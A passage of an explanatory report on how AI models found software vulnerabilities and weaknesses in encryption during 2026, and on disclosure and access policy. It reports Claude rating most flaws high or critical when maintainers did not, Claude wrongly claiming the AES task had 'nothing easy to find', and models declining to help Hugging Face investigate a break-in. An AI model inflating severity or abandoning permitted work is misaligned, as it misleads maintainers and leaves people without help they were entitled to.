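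The backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing, even on Anthropic's figures. A message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's totals for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported another 3,491 and maintainers repaired another 532. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller because some of those reports are mistaken or trivial, but someone has to read each report to find out which ones are.

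Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, although that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to repair. Anthropic has also sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones.

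Claude also tends to overstate the danger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. A maintainer with 40 reports labelled urgent therefore can't tell from the labels which to read first. KIberblick reports that since late October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

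Organisations with large paid teams coped better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In an update that May, Anthropic said the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of fixes. Firefox users benefit quickly because Mozilla can send them updates. For much other software, a fix still has to reach every company that built the faulty code into its own product.

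### Were attackers using the flaws?

According to VulnCheck, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities had added 93,450 entries for 2026 by 9 November. The company attributed 442 of them to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of those, or about 0.5%. Garrity thinks this counts against the claim that Mythos had found especially dangerous flaws. Coordinated disclosure could also explain the low rate, if maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers heard of them. Many of the flaws had been public for only a few months, so the number exploited will probably rise.

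### How long the lead lasts

Restricting one model delays attackers only until they can get another that is equally good. The clearest limit on that delay comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. In October 2026, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

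Other measurements of the gap are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a Claude model released in February. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap in general AI abilities at only 93 days on 3 December.

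If Mythos Preview followed the same pattern, an open-weight model would match it six or seven months after 7 April, between early October and early November. Maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by then. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos's unusually large jump, so defenders may have had longer. They may also have had less time, because Anthropic, like Columbia's physicists in 1939, could withhold only its own work, and AISI saw a comparable jump that same April in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

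Attackers who turn to open-weight models also face few obstacles. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two such models. A long run against a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a Claude model that got equally far. The institute concludes that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

By the end of October, some people were reconsidering their views on open models. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes that month's wave of critical disclosures, which people called "Black October", as the moment when the risks began to materialise. Lambert thought the strain on emergency security teams seemed to show that the system was working, because more people were repairing things, but expected the exponential rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off.

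### Removing attack material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't restrict access afterwards, so it has to limit the model itself. It could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect people.

Anthropic's explanation of Mythos suggests that removing attack manuals from a model's training data would have a limited effect. If hacking ability comes mostly from general skill at coding and reasoning, the model could keep most of that ability without the manuals. Removing the general skill as well would make the model useless to programmers.

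The method may still be worthwhile, because it would hinder most programmers only slightly and might make a task too difficult for some attackers. It would be a greater hindrance to defenders who build exploits to test their own software.

### Time for defenders, or power for a few

Firefox is the best argument for restricting access. Its maintainers had Mythos before most attackers had anything comparable, and used it to fix 271 flaws in one release. In Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a marketing page, Firefox's chief technology officer says that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux also had fixes ready before the public heard about the flaws Mythos had found. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started searching the same programs on the same day as the maintainers.

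One objection to restricting access concerns who chooses the defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a "differential access program" limited to a few major technology companies. Those companies maintain much of the world's software, so starting with them was sensible. But they also gained an advantage over smaller competitors, and a hospital or town council that depended on obscure software had to hope one of them would check it.

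Safeguards can shut out defenders as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in when the leading American models declined to help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, argues that if the means of attack are open, the means of defence should be too, but acknowledges that it can't control what people do with its models after release.

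Governments gain power from restricted access too. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its model with safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Access evidently returned in some form, since Anthropic was offering approved users a later version of Mythos by October. But defenders who rely on a restricted model can lose it suddenly for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

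The slow repairs weaken both positions. A head start does little good if maintainers spend it sorting through reports. But releasing the model to everyone would probably have brought them even more reports, from people with less reason to check them first. The restriction seems to have been right for the first few months, when partners were repairing the most widely used programs, and to have become less valuable since.

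### Controlled access for a more powerful solver

LawZero also expects Scientist AI to need restricted access. If other developers stay as close behind as they are in cybersecurity, restricting a dangerous ability gives defenders about half a year, so the developers restricting it should decide beforehand what defenders will do with that time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, although a shortage of people limited the work. The credits could pay for writing repairs as well as finding flaws, but a maintainer still has to check each repair before sending it to millions of machines.

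The developers would also need somebody else to judge whom they let in. A company that sells access has reason to approve large customers and, if it fears bad publicity, to say little about a breach. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be ideal for running large projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also ask for a report whenever the restrictions on access failed, which would have answered the questions left open in April.

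Half a year would be far too little time for some discoveries. Software maintainers can often repair a program within weeks of hearing about a flaw, but no similar repair can protect the human body from a new poison. If a solver found an easy way to make one, its developers would have to keep the answer secret until doctors had a treatment, and perhaps permanently. Some repairs in computing also take many years. When the weakness is in the mathematics of encryption, where AI also made discoveries in 2026, engineers may have to replace the method in every product that uses it.

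## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI in 2026

Maintainers can usually fix a flaw in a program by correcting a few lines of code, but a weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, even programs without mistakes. AI companies announced weaknesses in encryption methods in July, November and December 2026. The July and November findings put nobody's messages at risk, so Anthropic published them in full. The December announcement was about encryption that people use every day, and those who know the details have kept them secret.

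### A symmetry in HAWK

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who worked out the private key could forge signatures on payments or software updates.

RSA can produce signatures, but a large quantum computer could break it, because quantum computers can do certain calculations, including factoring, far faster than ordinary machines. Nobody has yet built one large enough to threaten RSA, but cryptographers are designing "post-quantum" methods to replace it. In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, asked for more post-quantum signature schemes. Nine candidates were left by May 2026, including one called HAWK.

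HAWK depends on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but HAWK's lattices have hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key is a disguised lattice and the private key is the transformation that removes the disguise.

The Hacker News describes earlier work by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who proved that one kind of symmetry would help an attacker. A symmetry is a way of moving a lattice so that every point lands where a point was before, as when you turn graph paper by 90 degrees. With the right symmetry, an attacker could search a lattice with about half as many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles did not know of one that would work against HAWK, but Claude Mythos Preview found one, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

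The work of searching a lattice grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the saving was enormous. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected cost of finding the key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 585 years for 2⁶⁴ steps but less than five minutes for 2³⁸. The steps in the real attack are more complicated, and Anthropic's program takes nearly four hours on a large server.

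HAWK's designers had published the smallest version only as a target for researchers to attack. For the two versions meant for use, the estimated number of steps needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for one and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the other. At a billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁸ steps would still take about 10¹⁶ years, so the attack could not forge signatures for either version.

Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry. Several copies of Mythos Preview, working together, found it in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 worth of computing. The researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

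Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, after sharing advance copies with the American government and companies. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition the next day. They could have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys, but it would then have compared badly with its rivals.

Coordinated disclosure was easy in this case because Anthropic knew whom to tell and nobody was relying on HAWK, so no users had to install a fix. NIST holds its competitions in public so that people can find such weaknesses early. In a previous competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

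### A wrong forecast about AES

Anthropic also announced a result on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version that Mythos Preview studied scrambles a message in ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best earlier attacks on seven rounds included a stage that tried 256 possible values one by one. Mythos Preview found a calculation that gives the same result for all 256, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

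A thief still couldn't use the attack, because it requires the victim to use a single key to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't work on the full ten-round cipher.

At first Claude would not work on the problem. The messages that Anthropic published are only about whether the task was possible, not whether Claude should help someone break a cipher. In one of them, Claude explained its lack of results by writing that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote its working instructions to look for new ideas. After a few more prompts and about three days of work, it found the faster method.

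Checking the result took longer than finding it. Anthropic could test the HAWK attack by running it and signing a message with the recovered key. Nobody could run the AES attack in full, so two researchers spent nearly a month verifying it. A company that finds a weakness in a cipher people are using may face the same delay before it can be confident that the weakness is real and warn them.

Anthropic ended its July account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. The company had not settled the question, as CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* noted, but it had to do so within months.

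### An attack that is faster only in theory

NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also depend on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them more efficient but might help an attacker.

On 16 November Anthropic gave drafts of four papers on lattices to the American government and several independent cryptographers. Unreleased Claude models had produced the results. One paper described a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices. The other three strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

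The new attack is faster than earlier ones if the lattices are large enough, but far slower at the sizes people use. Two invented formulas show how both can be true. Suppose that n measures the size of a lattice, and that the attacks need this many steps:

old attack: 2^(n/4)

new attack: 2^((log₂ n)³)

Here log₂ n is the number of times you must double 1 to reach n. It grows slowly, since doubling n adds only 1 to it, whereas doubling n also doubles n/4. The new attack must therefore win eventually, but it starts far behind:

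| n | log₂ n | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 13 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²¹⁹⁷ |
| 16,384 | 14 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

For lattices of size 1,024, the new method is worse than existing attacks. It is better at size 16,384, but would still take 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps, which no computer could ever carry out.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies, described the amount of computation the real attack needs as "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The speedup also depends on the size of each structured part of the lattice. The standards keep that size fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, so the stronger versions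 are no closer to the sizes at which the attack has an advantage.

The result still matters because other people may improve the attack. In the invented example, if somebody replaced the cube of log₂ n with its square, the new attack would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps at n = 1,024, far fewer than the old attack's 2²⁵⁶. The review group thinks improvements are likely soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the real standards.

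It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort. It recommended using the highest security level they can and preferably combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommended building systems in which one method can easily replace another. The group wants NIST to approve a wider range of methods, and it asked AI companies to report which systems resisted their models as well as which ones failed.

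*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a weekend of rumours that an AI company could break widely used encryption. Anthropic released the papers on Monday 30 November. It wrote that they had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that some security experts objected to the announcement because useful quantum computers are years away and RSA was unaffected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the research did not threaten the new standards, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

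The critics were right that nobody was in danger, but that was also a good reason to publish. Other mathematicians can now look for improvements while there is still time to change the standards. Keeping the papers secret would have left the people choosing those standards with less information.

### The weaknesses nobody would describe

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA told operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement that day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

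The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice papers, which many people had assumed it referred to. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as calling the discovery new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as those papers. Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and would not name the methods affected. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The British prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

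On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately made the discoveries while testing unreleased models "in recent months", and had promptly reported them to the American government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

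The two companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most official deadlines are later. A presidential order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 target for the most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional.

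Switching to a new encryption method cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. Suppose a clinic sends records that must stay private for ten years. If an eavesdropper copies them and learns a secret attack on the encryption three years later, the eavesdropper can read them during the remaining seven years. If the clinic changes its encryption in six months, only the records it sends after that are safe. The NSA warned that foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

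Signatures are easier to protect. A forger who learns the attack in three years gains little if everyone has stopped accepting the old kind of signature by then. This may be why the presidential order allows an extra year to replace signatures.

### What outsiders worked out

The NSA's guidance listed encryption methods that operators of secret networks should find and remove. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software. Valsorda compared the listed methods with those the NSA allowed as stopgaps and concluded that the attack was probably on a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method that uses shorter keys than RSA. He also thought the attack could probably run on ordinary computers, because the government had mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

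The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. The guidance contained no claim that anyone had broken the listed methods, and none of them is approved for these networks, so removing them could be a routine update. Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him the same form was broken, but cryptographers call a method broken if an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry out that attack. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

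In 1942 Flerov could infer only that an American bomb project probably existed. Readers of the NSA's guidance had an official statement that a weakness existed and a list of places where an attacker with a capable AI model could start looking for it.

### Who decided what to disclose

The three disclosures gave outsiders very different amounts of information, and the government had a larger part in the last one.

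| | HAWK and AES, July | Lattice papers, November | Weaknesses in current use, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic, after consulting the government and companies | Anthropic, after consulting the government and cryptographers | Anthropic, OpenAI and the government, in "close consultation" |
| Authority | The company's own procedures | The company's own procedures | Not fully public; an official cited the companies' commitments in a White House agreement |
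| Time from first notice to publication | Four to eight weeks for HAWK | 14 days | Unknown; no date for releasing the details |
| What the public received | Both papers and a working attack on the smallest HAWK | All four papers | Confirmation that weaknesses exist |

In July and November, nobody outside Anthropic had to approve publication. HAWK's designers could check the attack and withdraw their scheme, and the review group could tell the public how worried to be, but neither could stop the company. The government's role in December is less clear. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". That suggests an agreement rather than an order, but outsiders can't tell from it what would have happened if a company had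 wanted to publish.

In 1978 the government ordered Davida to keep his encryption device secret, and he could protest because he knew who had given the order. The mathematicians who know about the December weaknesses seem less able to protest. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that they have promised secrecy and could lose access to the most important event of their careers if they speak out.

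### Arguments about the secrecy

Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, complains that the government told people to hurry without telling them what was wrong. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no affected method. People were left to guess. Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin fell sharply while the shares of cybersecurity companies rose. An official had to reassure people that they did not need to hoard food.

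Soghoian worries more that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly. Before the year 2000, companies spent years finding and testing programs that might fail when the date changed. A similar project done in a rush could cost more and cause new failures. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thinks people have read too much into the warnings. He regards replacing the encryption as a strategic priority, not an emergency.

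Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to use them. If it did, everyone lost years in which they could have changed their encryption calmly. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws that its agencies find, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on mathematics. Whitehouse said the discovery was new, but he had heard about it from the Americans, so his remark does not settle whether the NSA already knew.

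The companies defend their research by arguing that people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and that early discovery gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They defend withholding the method by pointing out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. That is a good reason to withhold it, because the systems at risk will take months or years to replace, but it also suggests that the method will not stay secret for long. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third could do the same.

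A government that wanted to reveal nothing could have stayed silent, as GCHQ did about public-key encryption for more than twenty years. But organisations had been slow to replace encryption they believed was safe. A secret warning could have reached the largest companies, though probably not every hospital and town council. Those organisations also depend on suppliers. Whitehouse expects people whose devices update automatically to receive the new encryption without doing anything, and about 70% of British internet traffic already uses it.

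The general warning therefore seems justified, and so does withholding the method. The case for refusing to name the affected systems is weaker. An organisation with a thousand systems needs to know which hundred to replace first, and at present it has to rely on rumours or treat everything as urgent. Naming the affected systems would also help attackers, but less than it would have before the NSA published its list. The companies and the NSA may know something that changes this balance, such as an attack that would be easy to find once people knew where to look, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

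Independent reviewers could reduce the problem. In November the review group examined the papers for two weeks, then publicly explained in a few paragraphs what was and was not at risk. A similar group with access to the secret findings could confirm how urgent they are without describing them. Its members would need permission to disagree publicly with the government.

### What the models contributed

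In Anthropic's July account, Mythos Preview searched the literature, did mathematics, wrote programs and tested its own results. People chose what to attack, told HAWK's authors, consulted officials and decided when to publish. Anthropic did not report the model raising any concern about who might use the attack or who should hear of it first. This omission is weak evidence about what the model would have said if asked, because the researchers were mainly describing the mathematics.

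Claude's reluctance over AES is also weak evidence about its values. Claude started work once the researcher insisted that the task was worth trying, whereas someone who refused to design a poison for moral reasons would not change their mind on hearing that it was possible. Claude had misjudged whether the task was possible, and a filter that estimates harm could make the same mistake, since a model that thinks an attack is impossible will also think it harmless to search for one.

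In November, AI helped both to create the danger and to assess it. The review group used AI models to make the lattice attack as efficient as it could, and then to estimate how much computation it would need. The models did this at the cryptographers' request, and the cryptographers decided what to tell the public.

Less is known about the December discoveries, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not described how their models behaved. The companies said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption, so they evidently do not expect the models to avoid such work without safeguards.

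These models differ from LawZero's Scientist AI, an estimator that would only return probabilities. Mythos Preview works as an agent, pursuing a task for days and changing its approach when it fails. But people used these models as they might use Scientist AI, asking for a mathematical result and deciding themselves who should see it.

The new safeguards will have to distinguish a cryptographer testing a method from a spy trying to break it, although both may ask for the same calculation. The companies could allow attacks on methods that nobody uses yet, such as HAWK, and reserve attacks on methods already in use for approved researchers. This rule would be easiest to enforce when the user names the method, but a question about elliptic curves can look like pure mathematics, as Hardy's number theory did in 1940.
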